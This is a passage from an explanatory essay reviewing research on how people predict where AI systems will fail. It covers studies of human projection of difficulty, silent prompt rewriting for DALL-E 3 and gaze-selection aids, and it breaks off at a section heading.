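A speech recogniser does one job, so its users keep seeing similar errors. People ask a language model to draft emails, explain medical results, write code and do sums, and nobody can test it on every kind of request before relying on it. Users have to predict how it will handle new requests based on the answers they have already seen.

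It is hard to predict where a language model will fail, because a model that does well on one request may do badly on a similar one. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans describes users who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to another that looks much like it. Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged". Gans argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because users can't tell how reliable it is on their current request.

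### From one answer to the next question

People use a language model's past answers to judge whether it will get a new question right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function. Its inputs are a question, the model's answer and a new question, and its output is the person's belief that the model will get the new question right.

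To measure this function, the researchers asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Each person then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models and covered subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one question usually changed no one's belief about the other. The researchers then trained BERT, a fairly small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the later pairs from those it ranked highest. Beliefs therefore change more often in the resulting 18,972 examples than they would for random pairs.

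People's beliefs changed in predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. Accuracy was 60% when the prediction used only whether the first answer from the language model people were judging was right, and 69% when it also used whether both questions came from the same task. So people must have been responding to more about the questions than which task they came from.

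Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones. On 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer to one would change someone's belief about whether the model could answer the other, and a 32% chance that a right answer would. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers trained BERT on pairs chosen to change beliefs, but the survey responses showed the same imbalance. Difficulty seemed to matter too. If a model answered a basic question about colour correctly, people were unlikely to change their minds about whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but they were more likely to if it got the basic question wrong.

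### A better model that gives worse answers

Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model:

**accuracy in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*)**

Here *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of a user's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and *t*(*x*, *f*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Improving the model can raise *t* but lower accuracy in use if it leads people to ask more questions that the model gets wrong.

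Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who sees Model 2 succeed at arithmetic and advanced calculus may well conclude that it can do all of mathematics. Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind:

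| Model and what the user believes | Questions asked | Right | Wrong | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, "it can do arithmetic" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model 2, "it can do mathematics" | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Model 2, user knows its error boundary | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

Model 2 is at least as good on every question, but its answers are less accurate when the user chooses what to ask. Whether its user is worse off depends on how harmful mistakes are. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −β and an unasked question scores 0, the user of Model 2 scores 200 − 100β and the user of Model 1 scores 100. Model 2 is therefore better for its user when β is below 1 and worse when β is above 1.

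An update from Model 1 to Model 2 would have a perfect compatibility score, because it causes no negative flips (questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong). Someone who kept asking only about arithmetic would be no worse off. The harm comes when new successes lead users to trust the model with questions they used to avoid asking it, and the score doesn't cover those questions.

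The researchers also prove that whenever one model answers correctly on every question another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions makes the better model less accurate in use. But the proof allows any way of choosing questions, however foolish, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

Vafa and colleagues combined BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the real answers of eight models. They scored each model on how well the predicted beliefs matched its performance, giving more weight to wrong answers for more cautious users. GPT-4 scored highest for users who would ask a question if they thought the model had at least a 50% chance of getting it right, but lowest for users who required 99%.

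The second ranking is based on very small differences in score. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. Alpaca, a much smaller model than GPT-4, had the best score at 0.392, while GPT-4 scored 0.379. These scores mean that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to fail. The comparison also used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the ranking is out of date because the models are from 2023 or earlier.

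Some failures would have been hard for anyone to foresee. After participants saw Llama 2 correctly track which position each player held in a football match, they became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong. No sensible rule about similar questions would have predicted a right answer to the first and a wrong answer to the second. Regular users see many more answers than these participants did, but errors like this may still look random to them.

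### Expecting an AI to struggle where people do

When people do generalise, they seem to think of an AI as good or bad at things overall. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that this happens because of "human projection", in which people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for the AI, and that one underlying level of ability determines how well it does on everything.

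Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI would solve 80% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and a weak AI would solve 50% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, one result should change their opinion as follows:

| What the person sees | Chance of this if strong | Chance of this if weak | Chance that the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 20% | 50% | 29% |
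| Fails a hard problem | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| Solves an easy problem | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Solves a hard problem | 50% | 20% | 71% |

Failing an easy problem is the worst sign, and solving a hard one is the best. This is a sound way to judge a student, and designers of school tests use models of this kind. The trouble comes from using human difficulty to judge something that finds different problems hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that people perceive as

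**perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI**

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the acceptance rule.)

They tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave the same questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right, and did about as well on questions people found hard as on ones they found easy.

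The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected it to do worse on harder questions. They gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly, roughly 8 points too high, and a 65% chance on the hardest, roughly 17 points too low. Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and their estimates fell from about 85% on the easiest questions to 30% on the hardest. The first group's average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. Like the doctor who knew only the classifier's overall accuracy, they were well calibrated about the system as a whole but wrong about where it failed.

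The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because people pictured it as a person who is very good at mathematics, rather than because they project only partly. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans made predictions very close to those others made for ChatGPT.

Dreyfuss and Raux then showed people one of ChatGPT's answers and asked again about a different, very hard question. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised their estimate by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their estimate by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. The researchers acknowledge that the first difference may partly reflect similarity, since success on one hard question is direct evidence about other hard questions. An easy problem is less similar to the very hard question, which could explain why failing one had a smaller effect.

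Today's leading models would solve nearly all of these problems, so the flat 82% success rate no longer describes them. Someone who still expected a 65% success rate on the hardest problems would now underestimate the AI by even more. Projecting human difficulty onto a model can also help people when the model does fail more often on tasks that people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux say they are not making a general claim about AI from their results for one old model, but they cite more recent tests in which AI agents still struggled with tasks that people found simple.

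### Whether feedback corrects the mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, a person who projects fully, assuming that tasks harder for humans are also harder for an AI, never settles on using the AI for only some tasks. If they see it beat humans on hard problems, they conclude that it is more able than humans and must beat them on easy ones as well. Dreyfuss and Raux tested a weaker version of this prediction with 117 people.

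Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and after each choice they learned whether the answer was right. Humans were right on 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI was right on 66% of each. Participants then chose who would answer ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was humans for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

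For half the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The others worked with a "black box" described without reference to a person.

| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the hard problems only | 55% | 73% |

More than half of the Morgan group made the best choice, so full projection can't describe most people. Those who chose the AI for everything didn't lose much, since they could expect 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice. They also had little evidence to learn from. Someone who gave half of the 30 easy problems to each side would be trying to detect a true gap of 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 16 points.

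Both groups faced the same weak evidence, so it can't explain the difference between them. The black-box group trusted the AI less from the start, but even after the researchers adjusted for this, fewer people in that group chose the AI for everything. The evidence that they made better choices is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, and they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

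### Strange answers to parents' questions

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey compares a parent's question with questions that already have approved answers, and shows the answer to the closest match. When it fails, it gives good advice on the wrong subject. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on which brand of baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

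The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. Other parents had rated both answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. The bad answers were reasonable mistakes for half of the parents and unreasonable ones for the rest.

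| Outcome | Reasonable mistakes | Unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell 75% further after the unreasonable mistakes, and people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further. The figures on later use come from only about 15 people in one group and six in the other, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

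Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, because Dewey was usually right and the strangeness of its errors was unrelated to how often it made them. But a parent who has seen five answers doesn't know this. Chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food could well be worse on average than other chatbots, and if they are, it would be reasonable for the parent to trust Dewey less.

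Strange mistakes also have the advantage of being easy to spot. A parent who asks about car seats won't accidentally follow advice on baby food, but might follow advice that nearly fits the question. Errors that seem human may keep people using a chatbot but also lead them to accept more wrong answers.

### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

If people judge an AI most harshly for failing at easy things, they should pay less to use one that does. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, tested this with the diagram-drawing tool. All participants first watched it attempt the same ten diagrams, which ranged from a chain of three boxes to a branching arrangement of seven. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

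Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. The program drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, wrote a prompt and earned 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The best bid under these rules is what the chance is worth to the bidder, so a person who expects a 60% success rate and doesn't mind risk should bid 30 cents.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Success rate the bid implies |
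|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 42% |

The implied success rate fell by only 12 percentage points, while the success rate people had observed fell by 40. People may have doubted their own prompts as well as the tool, or disliked taking risks.

Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. That difference was not significant, but with a standard error of about 1 cent, the experiment can't rule out a true difference of 3 cents, which is how much two more failures lowered bids.

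This result may be consistent with human projection. Everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so a tool that failed on the easy ones must have succeeded on the hard ones. In the example with a strong and a weak AI, the chance of failing an easy problem and then solving a hard one is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for the strong AI and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% for the weak one. The chance of the opposite pattern is 40% for both, so a person can't infer from either pattern whether the AI is strong. The chances are equal only for certain numbers, though they are equal in one of the standard models of test performance. In other versions, the hard successes would still make up for some of the easy failures. In the Dewey experiment, both groups of parents saw the same three good answers, so nothing offset the strange mistakes.

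The average bid also can't show whether people learned where the tool failed. Suppose one participant learns that it fails on simple diagrams and bids 10 cents on those and 40 on complex ones, while another learns the reverse and swaps the bids. Both average 25 cents on an even mix of diagrams, which is what the new diagrams were, with two easy, two hard and four in between.

Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on two things people may want from an AI. Alignment means that the AI succeeds and fails where the user expected, and clarity means that the user is sure where it succeeds and fails. A calculator is unlike a person, since it never gets a sum wrong and can't write a sentence, but everyone knows what it can do. The diagram tool that failed on easy tasks was poorly aligned with expectations, but its failures were probably as easy to notice as those on hard tasks.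 The researchers had shown the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty so that people could see the pattern.

The clarity of the error pattern would also explain why the parents reacted more strongly than the people bidding on diagrams. The AI in the diagram task failed on short chains, which is a very simple pattern, whereas a parent could hardly guess which questions Dewey would misread. But the experiment didn't vary clarity, and the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. To test it, they suggest making the errors random or linking them to something people rarely notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect errors without a visible pattern to lower bids more than errors on easy tasks do.

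Two other results suggest that expectations still matter. People who saw AI fail on easy diagrams lowered their opinion of how useful it was to them more than people who saw it fail on hard ones. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. People who followed AI more closely did not show this difference, perhaps because they had already heard that AI fails at simple things. The researchers had not planned this second analysis.

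### Missed people beside a railway

People also judge simpler systems by what they themselves find easy. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 participants sequences of images with people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people that an AI had supposedly detected. In fact, Müller had placed them by hand, leaving out some people who were hard to see and others who were in plain sight. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100:

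| What the AI missed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 |
| Someone hard to see | 66 |
| Someone in plain sight | 54 |

Missing a person lowered ratings to around 70 even when that person was barely visible. Missing someone in plain sight lowered them further, as human projection would suggest, but this further drop was smaller than the first.

The missed person's location mattered more than either. The rating was 36 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks just in front of the train, and 82 when the hard-to-see person was far away and off the tracks. Participants had watched a video explaining that the AI could not judge danger and that its only task was to detect people. Müller concludes that they were judging the AI on more than its assigned task.

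The people missed in plain sight also tended to be closer to the train, which makes it harder to say how much it mattered that a mistake was obvious. When Müller compared only people on the tracks and close to the train, the AI got a lower rating for missing those who were hard to see (36) than those in plain sight (45).

People can give an AI a low rating for a dangerous miss without having a wrong mental model of it. Participants were grading the AI's work, not predicting its next error, and someone who knows that a detector can't recognise danger may still think that missing a person on the tracks is worse than other misses. But a safety inspector would learn little from such ratings about how often a detector misses people, because the ratings combine how often it fails with how much each failure matters.

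### Whether experience helps

Most of these participants saw only a few answers, while many people now use language models every day. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, found that more experienced users tried more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. According to the news site The Decoder, the experienced users' success rate was about 4 percentage points higher than newcomers' after adjustment for task type, model, use and country.

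Users may have learned which requests Claude handles badly, but they could also have learned to write better prompts without getting better at predicting its errors. People for whom Claude often failed may have stopped using it, which would raise the average success rate among those who stayed. Claude itself judged from the transcripts whether each conversation had succeeded, so a convincing wrong answer could count as a success.

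Such unnoticed errors matter for learning, because a user who takes a wrong answer for a right one will trust the model more on similar questions. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked for them in about 27,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025, leaving out two unusual groups of transcripts for most comparisons. Language models labelled how skilfully each user worked with the AI and whether anything went wrong:

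| Users | Conversations with a failure | Share of failures that were visible |
|---|---|---|
| Most skilled | 64% | 59% |
| Least skilled | 24% | 12% |

The skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. They also had far more visible failures to learn from. But this comparison is partly circular, because users who questioned the AI's answers counted as more skilled, and questioning an answer also makes a failure visible. The researchers didn't follow individuals over time, so the skilled users may have been critical from their first conversation.

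In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked with models that argued for an answer, and some models argued for the wrong one every time. Participants adjusted to how reliable the model was if they learned the right answers, but not significantly if they didn't. Even after learning that a model had argued for a wrong answer four times in a row, participants who had been unsure of their own answer still adopted the model's answer 61% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had been very confident.

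People who use a model without such feedback can end up no better at predicting it, or worse. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that people got worse at predicting a chatbot's behaviour after ten minutes of conversation with it. The study did not test whether they could predict if its answers would be correct.

People can also misjudge how much effort AI saves, which affects when it is worth using. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower, largely because writing a prompt took so long. The acceptance rule assumes that accepting an answer takes no effort, which is reasonable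 when a risk score is already on the screen but not when the user has to ask for the answer first.

Using AI did not correct this belief. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to think they would have been faster alone. Nobody told them how long the tasks would have taken without AI, so they had no way to find out that they were wrong.

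## When the system corrects its user: prompt rewriting and gaze selection

Designers can try to spare users the effort of learning to word a prompt or time a gesture by having the system correct their input. Some image generators rewrite a prompt before they draw anything, and a headset can guess which button someone meant to select. But people adapt to the correction, so its effect is hard to predict from how they behaved without it.

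### Copying a picture with an older or newer model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026, first posted in 2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of a better model depends on its users. In December 2023, they asked people to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, with the target picture on the screen beside their attempts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the 20% closest to the target. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

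The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with prompts rewritten by the language model GPT-4, which usually added detail. DALL-E 3 came with this rewriting on by default for developers, so for the version without it, the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged. This prevented most of the rewriting. Participants didn't know which model they had or that their prompts might be changed.

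The same prompt produces a different image each time, so the researchers generated ten images from each prompt. CLIP, the model that IntegrAI used to group photographs, converted each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers scored the image by how close its list was to the target's.

People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap grew as they went on. The extra words seem to have been descriptive, because nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of both groups' prompts.

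### Separating the model from the prompts

The DALL-E 3 group had a better model and also wrote different prompts. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. These are the gains over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts from DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

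Moving the old prompts to the new model produced 51% of the total gain. Another 48% came from replacing them with prompts written by people who had been using DALL-E 3. (The missing 1% is due to rounding.) Since the researchers had assigned the models at random and participants didn't know which one they had, the groups' prompts should have differed only because of the images people had seen.

The split between the model's contribution and the prompts' is a rough estimate. The gain from the new prompts had a *p*-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.015. If the model contributed 0.0084, the prompts' share of the total gain could range from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds.

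It also depends on the order of the comparison. If the researchers had changed the prompts first and the model second, the prompts would have accounted for only 0.0020, or 12%, of the gain. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because longer descriptions help much more when the model can follow them.

The same researchers ran a second experiment in 2025, in which 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs. One brief was for a brewery logo with a pine tree, hops and barley. Participants had no target to copy, so a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared pairs of logos and chose the one that better suited the brief.

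| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from DALL-E 3, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share due to the model | 51% | 92.7% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7.2% (not significant) |
| Extra length of DALL-E 3 users' prompts | 24% | 24.7% |
| Effect of rewriting on the gain | −58% | +3.2% (not significant) |

Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters most when the goal is fixed. Many different logos could satisfy the same brief, so a user has less need to control every detail. But the automated judge may have overlooked details that people had worked to get right.

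People lengthened their prompts by about the same amount in both tasks, although longer prompts clearly helped in only one. A change in how people write therefore doesn't show that they have learned what works. The same was true of slower speech with Oviatt and colleagues' simulated recogniser.

Old prompts can also carry over well to a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku to another language model, Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic revision clearly improved on the original prompt. Some automatic revisions reduced errors on one test by making the model answer "I don't know" more often, but accuracy fell on another test.

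### What silent rewriting did

When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts for DALL-E 3, they scored only 0.0069 higher than DALL-E 2 users, so rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95% interval 40% to 76%). In an earlier version of their paper, Jahani and colleagues report that GPT-4 often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning. Extra details might improve a picture when the user has no particular image in mind, but they do harm when the user is trying to copy one exactly.

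Prompts from DALL-E 2 users, who had never used DALL-E 3, gained 0.0084 when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 3 without rewriting. People who had used DALL-E 3 with the rewriter for the whole session did no better (0.0069), though the difference is too small to show that they did worse.

Rewriting could have lowered scores by spoiling prompts that would have worked well, or by making it harder for people to learn how to write good ones. Suppose someone adds "two wooden chairs" to a prompt, GPT-4 adds a rug, and the new image is further from the target. The user sees only their own words and the image, so they may conclude that mentioning the chairs was a mistake.

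The researchers could have separated these effects by running this group's original prompts without rewriting, but they replayed prompts only from the other two groups. If the original prompts had done as well as the other DALL-E 3 users' prompts, that would have meant people learned normally and the worse results came entirely from the rewriting afterwards.

A user who knows about the rewriting may be able to avoid it. *DEsignBench* (2023), which tested DALL-E 3 on design work, notes that people using the model through ChatGPT could ask ChatGPT to "exactly repeat the same prompt". It also found that longer, rewritten prompts improved the results of other image models, so the designers had good reason to offer rewriting. Participants in the copying experiment didn't know their prompts were being rewritten, so they had no reason to ask for them to be left unchanged.

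### Catching mistimed pinches

Some virtual reality headsets let people select an object by looking at it and pinching their fingers. Because the eyes move faster than the hand, people sometimes look away before they pinch (a late trigger) or pinch before their gaze reaches the target (an early trigger). *Design Principles & Issues for Gaze and Pinch Interaction* (2024) suggests that designers who know how often these errors happen in an interface can adjust its timing accordingly. This assumes people will keep making the same errors after the adjustment.

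In *Sticky and Magnetic*, Collins, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2026) tested a correction for each error. The "sticky" aid, for late triggers, kept a target selected for 50 milliseconds after the person looked away. The "magnetic" aid, for early triggers, surrounded each target with a field and counted a pinch as a hit if the person's gaze was inside the field.

Fifteen people at Google who regularly did gaze-and-pinch tasks took part, but technical failures left usable data from only nine. They had to select whichever circle lit up in a ring of nine, and the circle then flashed to show whether they had succeeded. Each person made 90 selections with no aid, 90 with each aid and 90 with both. The researchers varied the order of these conditions, but the lost data left it unbalanced.

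Raw gaze recordings let Collins and colleagues count would-be errors, the selections that would have failed without the aid:

| Aid | Average reduction in errors |
|---|---|
| Sticky | 3.58 |
| Magnetic | 39.45 |
| Both | 2.67 |

The paper describes these figures as mistakes per session but plots them as percentages. Either way, the magnetic aid corrected about four in ten selections. Yet neither the overall error rate (*p* = 0.86) nor the time people took per selection differed significantly between conditions.

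These results fit together if people aimed less accurately when they had the aid. Suppose someone makes 10 errors in 100 selections without it. If they aimed the same way with it, the magnetic field could correct at most those 10. But if they made 49 bad pinches, the field could correct 39 and still leave 10 errors.

Collins and colleagues conclude that participants learned to pinch before their gaze reached the target because they expected the system to compensate. The researchers say participants gave up precision for speed, but participants did not get significantly faster. Pinching early may have taken less effort, but the experiment did not measure effort.

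People may also have pinched early without expecting any help. The magnetic field moved the gaze marker to the centre of the target as soon as the gaze touched the field. If participants could see this marker, someone who always waited for it to reach the target would have pinched sooner with the aid than without it. They would still have been responding to the aid, but would not have had to learn that it corrected mistakes. Tracking would-be errors over the 90 selections might distinguish the two explanations, since learning should make these errors increase gradually.

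The results with both aids are harder to explain. If people had learned to rely on the magnetic field, they should also have relied on it when they had both aids, but the combined system caught fewer would-be errors than either aid alone. Late triggers also made up 47% of the errors that remained, compared with 7% without any aid. The study had nine participants and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

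Relying on the aid could cause errors outside the experiment. Collins and colleagues warn that when an interface has many targets close together, less precise selection could lead users to pick the wrong one. Someone used to the magnetic field might also miss often after switching to an app without one, much as they might after an incompatible software update.

### Why tests on old behaviour mislead

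A developer could test an upgrade by running old prompts on the new model, or test an aid by applying it to old gaze recordings. For DALL-E 3, this test would have shown only about half of the improvement in copying. For the magnetic aid, the test would probably have predicted fewer errors, because the recordings would not have included the extra bad pinches people made once they had the aid.

Jahani and colleagues use a simple formula that shows how both mistakes can happen. Let θ measure how well the system turns a user's effort into results, *s* the user's skill and *x* their effort, and let each unit of effort cost *k*. The quality of the result is

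**quality = 1 − *e*^(−θ*sx*)**

This rises with effort but never reaches 1. A user who wants the highest quality after subtracting the cost of effort should choose

**best effort = ln(θ*s*/*k*) / (θ*s*)**

A better system can raise or lower this amount. It makes each unit of effort more productive, which is a reason to do more. But it also gives good results with less effort, which is a reason to do less. Suppose *s* is 1 and an upgrade doubles θ from 0.25 to 0.5:

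| Cost of effort, *k* | Best effort, before and after | Quality before | Quality after, with old effort | Quality after, with new effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9, then 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.025 | 9.2, then 6.0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

When effort is a heavy burden, the user put in little with the old system, and the better system makes it worth putting in more. A test that assumes the user's old behaviour would predict a gain of 0.16, but the actual gain is 0.40. When effort is a light burden, the user was already getting good results and can now put in less. The same test would predict a gain of 0.09, but the actual gain is 0.05.

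The copying experiment resembles the first case, since people wrote longer prompts for DALL-E 3 and these improved their results. This fits poorly with the formula Jahani and colleagues use. They assume that effort is almost no burden to users, and under that assumption the formula predicts that users of the better model would put in less effort, which would reduce the gain.

If *x* stands for care in aiming, the magnetic aid is closer to the second case. In the formula, though, the user always keeps part of the improvement, whereas the error rate in the headset experiment hardly changed. People might give up the whole improvement if they aim only carefully enough to keep their errors tolerable.

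### Learning too much from one failed prompt

People in the copying experiment could compare each image with the target to help judge whether a change had worked. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied a less clear-cut task, in which ten people without AI expertise tried to improve a chatbot by editing its instructions. Participants tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing systematically, and drew broad conclusions from single successes and failures. If an instruction failed once, they might decide that the chatbot couldn't follow it. They also expected the chatbot to respond to instructions as a person would.

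One failure is poor evidence that a prompt is badly worded, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose one wording works 70% of the time and another works 50% of the time. Someone who tries each once will see the better one succeed and the worse one fail only 35% of the time. They will see the reverse 15% of the time, and the same result from both half the time. A user who abandons a wording after one failure has a 30% chance of giving up on the better one the first time they try it.

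Users can know that a result is wrong without knowing which words in the prompt to change. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning programmers who wrote and edited prompts for a model that generates code. The programmers struggled even when the problems suited their level and an automatic check determined whether the code was correct.

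### Whether habits change when models improve

Each person in the copying experiment used the same model throughout, so the changed prompts show how people with no habits from the older model wrote prompts for a better one. Users who are already accustomed to one model may change their prompts less when a developer replaces it.

Prompts to ChatGPT did change between 2023 and 2025. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from each year, taken from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly:

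| Feature of the prompts | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task requests that named the action wanted | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| The same, in opening prompts only | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| Requests and questions with politeness markers | 16.2% | 10.9% |

Sentence fragments, such as "to English" instead of "translate this to English", and material pasted in without instructions also rose, from about 8% to 17% of requests and questions. Šekrst and Karlić think people had come to expect the model to work out what they wanted. With DALL-E 3, people did the opposite and added detail. Both responses can make sense, because a chatbot can often infer that a user wants a translation, but an image generator can't infer what is in a picture it hasn't been given.

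The comparison can't show that anyone changed their habits, because many people started using ChatGPT between the two years. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, avoided this problem by following about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by about half across all users, but by only 6% to 10% within individual users' histories. Most of the overall change came from new users who wrote differently from earlier ones. People who became frequent users also wrote differently from the start, so their habits did not come mainly from practice.

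A new model may still lead some people to experiment again. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 chatbot users. Most settled into a small set of phrasings within a few conversations, but those who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection in which Hicke and Tomlinson found an unusually large share of heavy users. The service offered both models, so people chose when to switch, and some may have done so because they already wanted to try something new.

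## Training a classifier for the person who will override it

If users keep their old habits when a model changes, a developer could train the model to suit those habits. Ordinary training optimizes accuracy across all cases. But if a doctor reads the chart whenever a classifier's confidence is low, only its high-confidence errors affect the final decision.

Bansal and colleagues build a training method on this idea in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They assume the user accepts a recommendation when the model's stated confidence reaches the acceptance threshold, *c*, and otherwise decides alone.

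### A less accurate model with a better result

Suppose a right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and reading a chart subtracts 0.5. The doctor is always right after reading the chart, so the threshold is 75% and each chart the doctor reads earns 0.5. Two classifiers, each right exactly as often as its stated confidence implies, assess the same 100 patients:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
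| Patients at 95% confidence | 40 | 60 |
| Other patients | 60, at 70% | 40, at 50% |
| Right recommendations | 80 | 77 |
| Right recommendations the doctor accepts | 38 | 57 |
| Charts the doctor reads | 60 | 40 |
| Right final decisions | 98 | 97 |
| Average payoff per patient | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Model B is less accurate, but more of its right answers are on cases where the doctor trusts it. With Model B, the doctor makes one more mistake, which lowers the total by 2, and reads 20 fewer charts, which raises it by 10. This doctor never misreads a chart, so the only benefit of accepting more recommendations is saved effort. A doctor who sometimes misreads charts might also make fewer mistakes by accepting more recommendations.

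This trade-off arises when the model's form is too limited to get every case right, for example when it has to separate two labels with a straight line. Bansal and colleagues illustrate a case where moving the line misclassifies one cluster of points but moves another out of the region where the model is uncertain.

### What the method gained

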